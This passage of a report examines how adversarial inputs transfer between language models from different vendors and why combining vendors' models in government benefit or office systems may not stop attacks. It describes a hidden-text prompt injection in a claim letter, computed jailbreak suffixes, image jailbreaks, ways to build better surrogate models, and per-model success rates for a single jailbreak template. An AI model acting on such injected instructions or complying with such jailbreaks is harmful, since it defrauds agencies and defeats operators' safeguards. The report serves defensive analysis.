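# Transfer of Adversarial Inputs Across Language Models and the Limits of Vendor Diversity as a Defence

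## Adversarial inputs, approval rules and the arithmetic of joint failure

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a summary or a recommendation. Companies and public agencies buy access to models from developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and use them to process documents written by outsiders, some of whom have a reason to influence the reply. An *adversarial input* is text, an image or a file crafted to make a model produce an output its operator does not want. Such an input often works on models from several developers, including models on which its author never tried it. This is a problem for any organisation that buys from several developers in the hope that an attack on one model will fail on the others.

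Suppose a state agency uses a model to check claims for unemployment benefit. A man who still has a job files a claim and attaches a letter, supposedly from a former employer. Below the signature, he has added a sentence for the model in type too pale for a clerk to notice. It states that the office has already verified the letter and that the correct recommendation is to pay. The agency's software extracts all the text, including the pale sentence, and passes it to the model with the agency's own instructions as one sequence of text. If the model recommends payment, the man has defeated it without access to the agency's computers.

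This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction placed in material that a model processes so that the model follows whoever wrote the material instead of its operator. A *jailbreak* is an adversarial input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid, such as give instructions for making a weapon. A safeguard is any mechanism, inside the model or around it, meant to stop harmful inputs or outputs. The benefit claimant never converses with the model, so he can attack it only by injection. No known way of formatting the input prevents this. The *API Documentation* for USAi, the US federal government's shared AI platform, advises developers to treat uploaded files and web pages as untrusted and not to assume that cleaning the text will prevent injection.

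*Transfer* occurs when an input made against one model, the source, succeeds on another, the target. An attacker who cannot reach the agency's model can prepare the sentence on a *surrogate*, a model that he can inspect or query freely, and rely on it transferring to the agency's model. Researchers measure transfer by replaying attacks that worked on one model against others and counting the successes. They report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, which means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the attempts. A rate of 10% may cover every attack tried, or only attacks that had already worked on another model.

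### One model for each case, or several models on the same case

An agency with contracts with several vendors can send each case to just one model, for instance claims from the northern counties to a Google model and the rest to an OpenAI model. It can also send every case to all the models and combine their verdicts. These two arrangements present an attacker with different problems.

When each claim goes to only one model, an adversarial sentence has to fool only that model. Suppose an agency splits its claims equally among three vendors' models, which wrongly approve 5%, 10% and 30% of hostile claims. A fraudster who doesn't know which model will check his claim succeeds 15% of the time on average. If he finds out which claims go to the weakest model, he can target it and succeed 30% of the time, because the other two models never check his claim. Splitting the claims still limits the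 damage from a sentence that works on only one vendor's model. The other two thirds of the claims are unaffected, and the agency can move the exposed third to another vendor once it notices the fraud. This benefit shrinks as attacks transfer more readily between models.

The large government platforms now in use work this way. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's purchasing, opened USAi to federal agencies in August 2025 as a free place to experiment. Since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). GSA is now moving from small pilots towards operational use, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). In November 2026 the platform listed 27 models from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI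 and xAI. Software that sends a request to USAi has to name one of these models. Agencies can also use a USAi console to compare models and choose one for a task, but they do this before the work begins, and the comparison plays no part in individual cases.

The choice of model on USAi also determines which safeguards apply. Requests to the OpenAI and xAI models pass through a Microsoft Azure content filter that includes protection against prompt injection. For the Google, Anthropic and Meta models, USAi adds nothing to the developers' own safeguards, and agencies that build their own applications have to supply any others they need. An agency that switches from an OpenAI model to a Google one loses the Azure filter. If an agency uses an OpenAI model and an xAI model as two separate lines of defence, the same filter sits in front of both, so an injection that evades it has bypassed one safeguard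 on both models.

GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT for document-heavy unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". Avoiding dependence on one supplier is a sound commercial reason to have three, but it does not ensure that their models fail on different inputs.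 The selection does not ensure this either, since a contract dispute helped determine which models were included.

Outside the United States, Japan's Digital Agency began a trial of its Gennai system in May 2026. The trial is due to run until March 2027 and cover about 180,000 officials across all ministries, according to AiSeek's *Government AI ‘Gennai’ launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). The agency has also decided to add a service built on an OpenAI model for its own staff, according to AiSeek's *Japan’s Digital Agency to Add OpenAI’s Frontier LLM Service to ‘Gennai’* (2026), which gives no launch date.

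None of the published accounts of these three platforms describes models from several vendors deciding a case together. GenAI.mil comes closest. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, pointed out that its users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", which they would do by hand, putting the same question to each model. Three platforms are a small sample, and some public body may well run a panel of models by design without having announced it. All three are also general office tools, quite different from a system that pays or refuses benefits.

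### Who gains from each approval rule

An office that has several models review the same claim needs an *approval rule* to combine their verdicts into one decision. Below, a model "fails" when it recommends paying a fraudulent claim.

If any model may approve a claim, the claim goes through as soon as one recommends payment. The fraudster needs to defeat only one model and can choose the easiest, so the office is at least as vulnerable as its weakest model. Each added vendor gives him another model to attack. The rule helps honest claimants, because a mistaken refusal by one model does no harm if another approves the claim.

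If every model must approve a claim, any fraudulent claim that gets through has got past the strongest model, so the office is at least as strong as that model, however poor the others are. But the office also refuses more honest claims. If each of two models wrongly refuses 5% of honest claims and their mistakes are independent, the office refuses 9.75% of honest claims when both must approve, compared with 0.25% when one approval is enough.

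A majority rule needs at least three models, and with three the fraudster has to defeat two. This can leave an office worse off than its best model alone, although people tend to see it as a safe compromise. Suppose one model wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent claims and the other two both wrongly approve the same 20%. Those two outvote the better model, and the office pays 20% of the fraudulent claims. How the three rules compare under a determined attack depends on how much the models' failures overlap.

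When the models disagree, an office can pass the file to a caseworker instead of refusing the claim. This spares some honest claimants a refusal and alerts the office to an attack that fooled only some of the models. USAi recommends meaningful human review of a model's output before it drives a consequential decision, and says reviewers should have enough context and authority to reject it.

### The joint failure formula

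Under the rule that all must approve, the office wants to know how often two models fail on the same claim. Let p₁ be the probability that the first model fails on a hostile claim and p₂ the probability that the second does. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the answer in a form that holds exactly for any two components that receive the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂) )

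The first term is the probability of joint failure if the models failed independently. The second corrects for *correlated failure*, the tendency of components to fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts. The second term can be derived by scoring each model 1 on a claim where it fails and 0 where it does not. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models fail, so the average of the product is the probability of joint failure. That average equals p₁·p₂ plus the covariance of the scores, by the definition of covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

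If each model fails on 10% of hostile claims, the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0, both models fail on 0.01, or 1% of the claims. With ρ = 0.6, they both fail on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Out of 1,000 hostile claims, 100 would get past one model alone. Adding an independent second model cuts that to 10, while adding one with a correlation of 0.6 cuts it only to 64. The correlated model still stops 36 claims that the first let through, but the office that multiplied 10% by 10% has underestimated the number of claims that get past both models more than sixfold.

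| Correlation ρ | Both models fail | At least one fails | Second fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 17.1% | 28.9% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 15.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100.0% |

The third column gives an office's losses when approval from either model is enough. These losses fall as the correlation rises, because a fraudster has fewer separate weaknesses to exploit when both models fail on the same claims. Diversity therefore increases losses under this rule, although it reduces them when both models must approve a claim.

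The table includes correlations of 0.21 and 0.43 because models from different vendors have shown them with no attacker present. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave 41 questions to one leading model from each of six developers. The answers were in a folder of invented financial documents, some of them irrelevant to the question. The average correlation between two models' patterns of right and wrong answers, over all 15 pairs, was 0.43. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by at least four. Sánchez then found that the marking program had rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as an unexpected date format. Under a provisional re-marking, the two figures fell to 0.21 and 14%. The program would have rejected the same date format from every model, so some of the first correlation probably came from the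 marking. The correlation was positive under both markings, but Sánchez declines to treat either number as the size of the effect, which seems right with only 41 questions, all about finance.

The correlation is also easy to misread when the models' failure rates differ. Suppose one model fails on 10% of hostile claims and another on 30%. If every claim that defeats the better model also defeats the worse one, the worse model adds no protection, yet ρ is only about 0.51, which could be mistaken for partial independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore caution against comparing correlations between pairs with different failure rates without first adjusting for the difference.

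### Chance errors and deliberate attacks

The formula treats p₁, p₂ and ρ as fixed. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, because people don't submit more smudged scans or unusual employment contracts after one confuses a model, but a fraudster can change all three numbers.

A fraudster can raise the rate at which two models fail together by choosing the input, even if the models don't change. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of hostile text. One kind fools each model half the time, independently, and the other four never work. Averaged over all five kinds, each model fails 10% of the time and both fail together 5% of the time. But a fraudster who learns which kind works and sends only that gets past both models 25% of the time.

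He may also retry. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both models, 69 attempts give him a better than even chance of at least one success. If the chance is 6.4%, he needs 11. An agency can limit how often one person files, and repeated failures under one name ought to attract attention. But he can rehearse elsewhere without leaving the agency any such record, since most of the models on USAi's list are commercial products that anyone can rent.

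Once a text has worked, the fraudster can reuse it under other names or sell it. As long as the agency keeps the same models and instructions, the text's chance of succeeding on the next claim is far above 1% or 6.4%. The agency may therefore make a wrong payment for every identity he has to file under, whereas a random error leads to only one.

Engineers who study redundant systems encountered this problem before language models existed. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace it to work by Littlewood and Strigini in 2004, who extended the analysis of coincident failures to security, where the common cause is an attacker looking for what the components share. Biggio, Fumera and Roli later argued similarly that an attacker can defeat a system of several classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) with no more effort than it takes to defeat one, by targeting a property they all share.

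An *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, also makes ρ hard to measure. An experimenter can craft a separate text against each of two models and record which frauds succeed against each. Even if the same frauds succeed against both, this does not show that the models fail together, because the formula requires both models to receive the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a prompt written fluently to pass a filter that looks for unnatural wording. Fluency does not help the prompt pass a second safeguard that judges its meaning, so there may be no single prompt that beats both safeguards, even though each can be beaten separately.

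That offers only limited reassurance to an office where every model must approve a claim, because a fraudster could write one passage for each vendor's model and put them all in the same letter. He would then not need any passage to transfer between models. Each passage may or may not still work with the others beside it, and testers cannot find out from failure rates measured one model at a time or from a correlation measured on texts that were not written with the whole panel in mind. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the success of an attack on the assembled system as a separate quantity, which testers have to measure by attacking that system.

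## Computed suffixes: the 2023 attack that crossed developers, and why attacks transfer

Researchers first observed transfer in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed barely visible changes to images that made a neural network misname what they showed. The same changes also fooled another network trained on a different part of the image collection. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed both effects to networks responding to their input in a largely linear way. Many tiny changes that push the answer in one direction add up to a large change, and networks trained for the same task tend to share that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single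 pattern that fooled a network on most photographs and also worked well on other networks.

Text is harder to attack in this way because a program can make a pixel slightly darker but can only swap a word for another one. Automatic searches for text that would defeat a language model's refusals had little success until the summer of 2023.

### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, took a request that a model would normally refuse and appended an *adversarial suffix*, a string found by computation. Their search does not specify the harmful answer. It aims only to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun that way usually goes on to answer. For a request r and a suffix s, the search tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

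L(s) = −log P(agreeing opening | r followed by s)

P is the probability the model gives to the agreeing opening. If P is 0.9, L is about 0.1, and if P is 0.01, L is about 4.6.

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The suffix was 20 tokens long. The program starts from an arbitrary string and estimates which replacement tokens would lower L. It tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best one and repeats this 500 times. The result often looks like gibberish.

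The estimates require the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Developers of open models publish these, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish them for the products that Zou and colleagues wanted to attack. The team therefore used open models as surrogates: two sizes of Vicuna and, for one of the suffixes, two sizes of Guanaco as well. They summed L over 25 harmful requests and all the surrogates, so a suffix scored well only if it worked on many requests and several models.

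### Success on the closed models of 2023

The team then tried the suffixes on 388 other harmful requests to five closed models. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Target | No suffix | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Three suffixes joined together | Any of these four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
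| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked, which suits an attacker who can retry. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%.) PaLM 2's figures also favour the attacker, because the team drew eight replies to each attempt and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful.

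Suppose an office in 2023 had required both GPT-4 and Claude 2 to approve a claim, and attacks on claims had succeeded as often as these did. No more than 2.1% of the attacks could have got past both models, because that was the most that got past Claude 2. If either model's approval had been enough, at least 46.9% would have succeeded. But Claude 2 alone would also have let through no more than 2.1%, so the low figure is evidence for choosing a resistant model and shows little about the value of having two.

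The results for joined suffixes are relevant to a fraudster who puts a separate passage for each vendor's model into one letter. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but cut it by more than half on PaLM 2. GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification. Passages can therefore interfere with one another, though the three suffixes all came from similar surrogate models and none was written for a particular target.

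These tests also differ from a benefits office in the output the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues sought content that developers train their models to refuse, whereas a benefits model has to recommend paying claims every day. A model that resists suffixes because it is good at refusing dangerous requests may have no resistance to a sentence in a letter that steers it towards recommending payment.

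### Models on which the suffixes failed

The 2023 paper's title called the attacks universal and transferable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that claim on 13 open models. They repeated the search with the same surrogates, made three suffixes for each combination, and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the bare request, counting any fall as zero. They judged the replies with a separate model trained to recognise harmful content instead of the earlier check for particular phrases.

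The average rise was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Decreases counted as zero, so none of the suffixes can have helped on those models. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco and to MPT, another open model. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

The developers of the most resistant models had trained them by *preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Developers of most of the other models had used only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. As a group, the models with only supervised fine-tuning refused plain forbidden requests quite reliably but often complied once a suffix was added. An agency that tests candidate models with forbidden requests, but without suffixes, would not notice this difference between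 the two groups. The kind of training cannot be the whole explanation, however, because OpenAI also used preference optimisation for GPT-3.5, on which the suffixes worked well.

Meade and colleagues next ran the search directly on six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs. Again they found no consistent transfer, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The Llama 2 result is weak evidence that closely related models can fail on different inputs, because some of the suffixes barely worked on the models they were made on. Those made on the larger version raised the success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three made on both versions together got no harmful reply from either.

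The paper shows that a few runs of this search, each lasting up to 24 hours, do not reliably find a transferable suffix for these models. Such a suffix may still exist, and an attacker who can run the search many times, and has somewhere to test the results, needs only one of those runs to succeed.

### Why computed images transferred poorly

Many current models accept pictures as well as text, which matters to an office that receives scanned documents. Computed attacks on the surrogate are easier with pictures than with text, because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually, but for years the results hardly transferred to other models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested an earlier method that combines a computed image with a computed suffix. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to its surrogate, a Qwen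 model with 7 billion parameters. On five other open models it averaged 20%, about half the rate at which those models complied without any attack.

Cui and colleagues blame *overfitting*, in which a search exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. The earlier searches rewarded an image only for producing one exact sequence of words. This made the score fluctuate erratically with small changes to the image, and the search settled on fragile pixel patterns that happened to suit the surrogate. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar effect with text. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of a search and then declined, although the suffix kept improving slightly on the surrogates.

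The 2026 method, UltraBreak, changes the search by shifting, turning and resizing the image at random and penalising speckled patterns, so that only robust shapes remain. It also rewards replies with the right meaning, whatever their exact wording. On the same set of requests, its image succeeded 82% of the time on the surrogate and 71% on average on the five other open models. Without the constraints on the image, success rose on the surrogate and fell on the others, as expected if the constraints prevent overfitting.

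Part of the effect came from written instructions that accompanied the image. On another set of requests, those instructions succeeded 25% of the time on four open targets without the image and 58% with it. The gain was smaller on small closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where UltraBreak averaged 32%, compared with 20% for the bare requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was again the most resistant of the three, but its rate still rose from 6% with no attack to 16%. The earlier failures were therefore due in good part to the search method, and an agency should not assume that an image computed on one model will fail on others.

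### Features that many models learn

Zou and colleagues summarise an explanation of transfer that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 for image classifiers. Training data contain patterns that help predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse. For instance, a faint texture might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Any network that learns from such photographs is likely to use the texture, so a change that reverses it can fool networks from different developers.

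Research on images gives this some direct support. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the perturbations that several networks yield for the same image. The averaging largely cancels the noise specific to each network, and what remains includes features that a person can recognise. The finding held for five attack methods and three image collections.

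The evidence for language models is more anecdotal. Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some suffixes read like instructions to begin by agreeing, although the search had started from an arbitrary string. UltraBreak's constraints produced shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes work on many models because developers commonly train such models to read text in pictures. In both cases, the search seems to have found patterns that models from several developers had learned to respond to.

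Shared features help explain why attacks transfer between models trained on much the same text, but they aren't enough to predict which models will share a weakness. Shared features alone gave no reason to expect that Claude 2 would resist suffixes that worked on more than a third of requests to its predecessor.

### Models trained on other models' answers

Zou and colleagues suggested that success rates on the GPT models may also have been high because Vicuna, the attack's surrogate, had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*, and it made Vicuna a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its distilled copy.

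They suggested testing this with surrogates distilled from other companies' models. They also reported that suffixes made on Llama models trained on Claude's answers did better on average, across a group of closed models, than suffixes made on other surrogates. This result supports the idea only weakly. If common ancestry were the cause, the gain should have appeared mainly on Claude, and we can't tell whether it did from an average over several companies' models.

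Attacks can also transfer between models that share no ancestry. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's output cannot explain success rates of 36% on Google's PaLM 2 and 38% on Anthropic's Claude 1. The choice of surrogates mattered a great deal for Claude 1, where suffixes made on Vicuna alone had succeeded only 2.6% of the time before the team added Guanaco to the search. An agency should still ask about ancestry, because two vendors' models may be more closely related than their brands suggest if one developer has trained on the other's output.

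### Similar internal representations

A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. These lists are its *internal representations* of the text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) proposed that a jailbreak exploits a flaw in these representations and should therefore transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. Shared ancestry and shared training data would be special cases of this explanation, because both make representations more alike.

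They took 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and examined all 380 source-target pairs. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 adversarial inputs. They drew ten replies to each input from every model, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. An input's *strength* on a model is its average score over the ten replies. The input counts as a success if at least one reply scores 0.5 or higher.

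To measure similarity they used 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most like it, and then checked how far two models agreed about these neighbours:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, they share 50 of 150 distinct links for each prompt, and their similarity is 0.33. Similarities above 0.5 were rare.

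Angell and colleagues then asked how well an input's strength on the source predicted success on the target. They measured the probability that an input which succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one which failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictions were always good between very similar models, but between less similar models they ranged from good to poor, so a buyer who picks dissimilar models may still get a pair with the same weaknesses. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

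This measure concerns the ranking of attacks, so it could be high even if very few succeeded on the target, provided those few were among the strongest on the source. Attack strength does help explain the failures within the Llama 2 family, though. Those suffixes were weak on their source, so under the theory we would not expect much transfer even to a very similar model.

A correlation across existing models might have some other cause, so Angell and colleagues tested the effect of making models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a model from one family on answers by a model from another. The training data combined the second model's answers to 52,000 instructions, all harmless, with 5,120 of the first model's own refusals to preserve its safeguards.

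When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was retrained to imitate a Gemma model with 27 billion, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two experiments it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three, strong attacks on the retrained model then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, both for the existing collection of jailbreaks and for suffixes newly computed on the retrained model. Similarity levelled off early in training and transfer followed a slightly different course, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. Even so, the experiments are much better evidence of a cause than the correlation is.

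It also gives an attacker a way to build a better surrogate. The models imitated here were open, but the method needs only a model's answers to innocent questions, which anyone can buy from a commercial vendor. Because such questions would look like ordinary use, an agency's vendor could watch for people probing its safeguards and still miss the preparation.

### A theorem about similar linear models

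For linear models, the simplest kind, one can calculate exactly how much damage carries over. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied collections of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data but reach their decisions differently. A *linear model* multiplies each feature of a case by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total is its decision. The *margin* is the size of that total, counted as positive if the decision is right and negative if it is wrong.

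Suppose an attacker can move a case by a distance η, and spends all of it on fooling one model. For any other linear model with weights w, the theorem gives

new margin = old margin − η · ‖w‖ · cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, treated as an arrow, and θ is the angle between the two models' arrows. The attacker moves the case directly against the first model's arrow, and only the part of that movement that lies along the other arrow affects the other model. At an angle of 0° the other model suffers the full damage, at 60° half of it, and at 90° none. Beyond 90° the attack makes the other model more secure.

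This assumes that the attacker ignores the other model, but he can also aim at several at once. If k models have arrows of equal length, all at right angles to one another, he can divide his movement evenly among them and reduce every margin by η · ‖w‖ / √k. To reduce each margin by as much as he could reduce one alone, he must move √k times as far, which is about 1.4 times for two models and 1.7 times for three. Attacking several linear models together therefore takes only moderately more movement than attacking one, even if the models are completely dissimilar.

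Other kinds of model may be harder to attack together. Hsu and colleagues also tested decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Among equally good trees, those that disagreed most with the attacked tree on ordinary data were the most accurate on the altered data. The researchers note that attacking several diverse trees at once takes much more computation, and that an input that fools all of them may not exist.

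One of their results applies to any two systems that give yes-or-no verdicts, including language models that recommend paying or refusing a claim. On a set of attacked cases, the systems' error rates cannot differ by more than the share of those cases on which they disagree, because wherever they agree, both are right or both are wrong. If an attack fools one model on 90% of claims and a second model disagrees with it on 10% of them, the attack fools the second on at least 80%. A vendor's comparison of models on honest claims does not measure how often they disagree on attacked ones.

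### Transfer rates measured in 2026

Recent measurements cover more attack methods, many of which use readable text instead of computed strings. In *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods. They prepared attacks on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B) and replayed them on three target models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B). The most transferable method succeeded on the targets 43% of the time on average, and the least transferable 4%. These rates count every prompt, including those that had failed on the source model.

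For three of the methods, the average ratio of success on the target to success on the source was above 1. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source is better protected than the target. A text that narrowly fails against a strong model may still work on a weaker one. This is a problem for an office where any one model may approve a claim, because an attacker who has practised on a well-defended product can expect the cheapest model on the panel to be easier to fool.

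All three targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the 43% does not apply to the leading commercial products. In direct attacks, the same method succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models tested. It never succeeded against OpenAI's o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, and it succeeded in 5% of attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The models also differed in which direct attacks worked on them. ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as a harmless task, succeeded 80% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on Qwen2.5-Max. ActorBreaker, which works through a conversation of several turns, succeeded 73% of the time on Qwen2.5-Max and 36% on Claude. Of the 13 methods, CodeAttacker would be the best single choice against both models, with success rates of 40% on Claude and 70% on Qwen2.5-Max. An attacker using it would probably defeat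 both no more than 40% of the time, about half the best rate against either model alone. The second model therefore adds protection here, unlike with GPT-4 and Claude 2. The estimate is rough, because the researchers attacked each model separately and an attacker might be able to combine two methods in one text.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, studied an attacker with no expertise who picks from 70 published jailbreaks. A *bandit algorithm*, which tries options and gradually favours those that succeed, learns on a surrogate which jailbreaks to use. The attacker then transfers these preferences to the target, using them to choose jailbreaks for new requests. Jailbreaks chosen with preferences learned on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 88% of the time on Google's Gemma 3 27B. However, the requests were unusually effective on their own. The 15 open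 models in the study complied with 44% of them on average without any jailbreak.

Shukla and colleagues tried only one commercial target, xAI's Grok. Attacks based on preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, succeeded 21% of the time. The researchers describe this test as preliminary, and the rate varied considerably with Grok's settings and even with the time of day. It is also hard to say how much of the 21% came from transfer without knowing how often Grok would have answered the same requests with no jailbreak.

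## One written jailbreak tried on 23 models from seven developers

An attacker can also write a jailbreak by hand, without computing anything or seeing a model's weights. In April 2025 two organisations reported jailbreaks of this kind that worked on nearly every major service. The CERT Coordination Center's public notice VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), describes two. The first worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the second worked on seven of the same eight, with almost identical wording each time. Four days later, Sestito's *Universal Bypass Discovery* (2025) described a technique from the security company HiddenLayer and listed models from eight companies on which it had worked. HiddenLayer's researchers, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, said that a single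 prompt could defeat almost all of these models without changes.

Neither list gives success rates, so a service may be on it because of a few bad answers. HiddenLayer also sells software that monitors models from outside, and Sestito's argument that developers could hardly fix the problem by retraining supports the case for buying it. Still, the two reports together suggest that in spring 2025 an office could have combined models from almost any of the leading vendors and remained vulnerable to a single jailbreak prompt.

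### The same template on 23 models

In 2026 a researcher tried one jailbreak, with identical wording, on 23 models from seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Z.ai. The test did not include OpenAI's models. The jailbreak is a template into which the user inserts any forbidden request. The researcher had got a first version working on a single model in two or three hours in September 2025, using techniques that others had already published.

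The researcher used the jailbreak with 179 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was, and only a 1 counted as a success. Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the researcher tested most of the 23 models twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. The table shows the success rate for some of the models.

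| Model | Developer | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 99.4 | no such mode |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 0.6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 99.4 | 23.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 20.1 | 0 |
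| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 91.6 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | SpaceXAI | 17.3 | 30.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 0 | 0.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 13.4 | 0 |

The template succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, which came from five developers. The one success on Muse Spark was probably a scoring error. Each success rate comes from a single run, in which one answer changes the rate by 0.6 percentage points.

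Suppose an office had approved a case only when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2.5 all approved it with reasoning off, and attacks on cases had worked as well as this template. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted none of the 179 requests and the other three models resisted one each, so the template beat all four on at least 176 requests, or 98%. Adding the three other vendors would therefore have stopped at most three of the 179 attacks. Adding Claude Sonnet 5 would have cut the success rate to zero, but so would using Sonnet 5 alone.

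Reasoning helped most models resist the jailbreak. Kimi K3 identified the template as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with reasoning on, apparently because it accepted the request at once and used the reasoning to produce a more detailed answer. An agency that switches reasoning off to save money may therefore make one vendor's model much more vulnerable and leave another's unchanged.

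A model's developer is a poor guide to its resistance. The template always worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on the three newer Claude models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and its newer Muse Spark differed almost as much, most likely because of filters around Muse Spark. Meta's service blocked all 179 of the template's requests when Muse Spark was reasoning and 114 when it was not. Llama 4 Maverick is an open model, so anyone who runs it has to supply such filters.

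A product's resistance can also change while its name stays the same. In autumn 2025 Grok 4 was among the models that the template defeated most reliably. By the later test the template's success rate against it had fallen to 11%, and the researcher suspects that SpaceXAI had since added safeguards. An agency would have to repeat its tests to notice a rise or fall in resistance.

### Different weaknesses, one text

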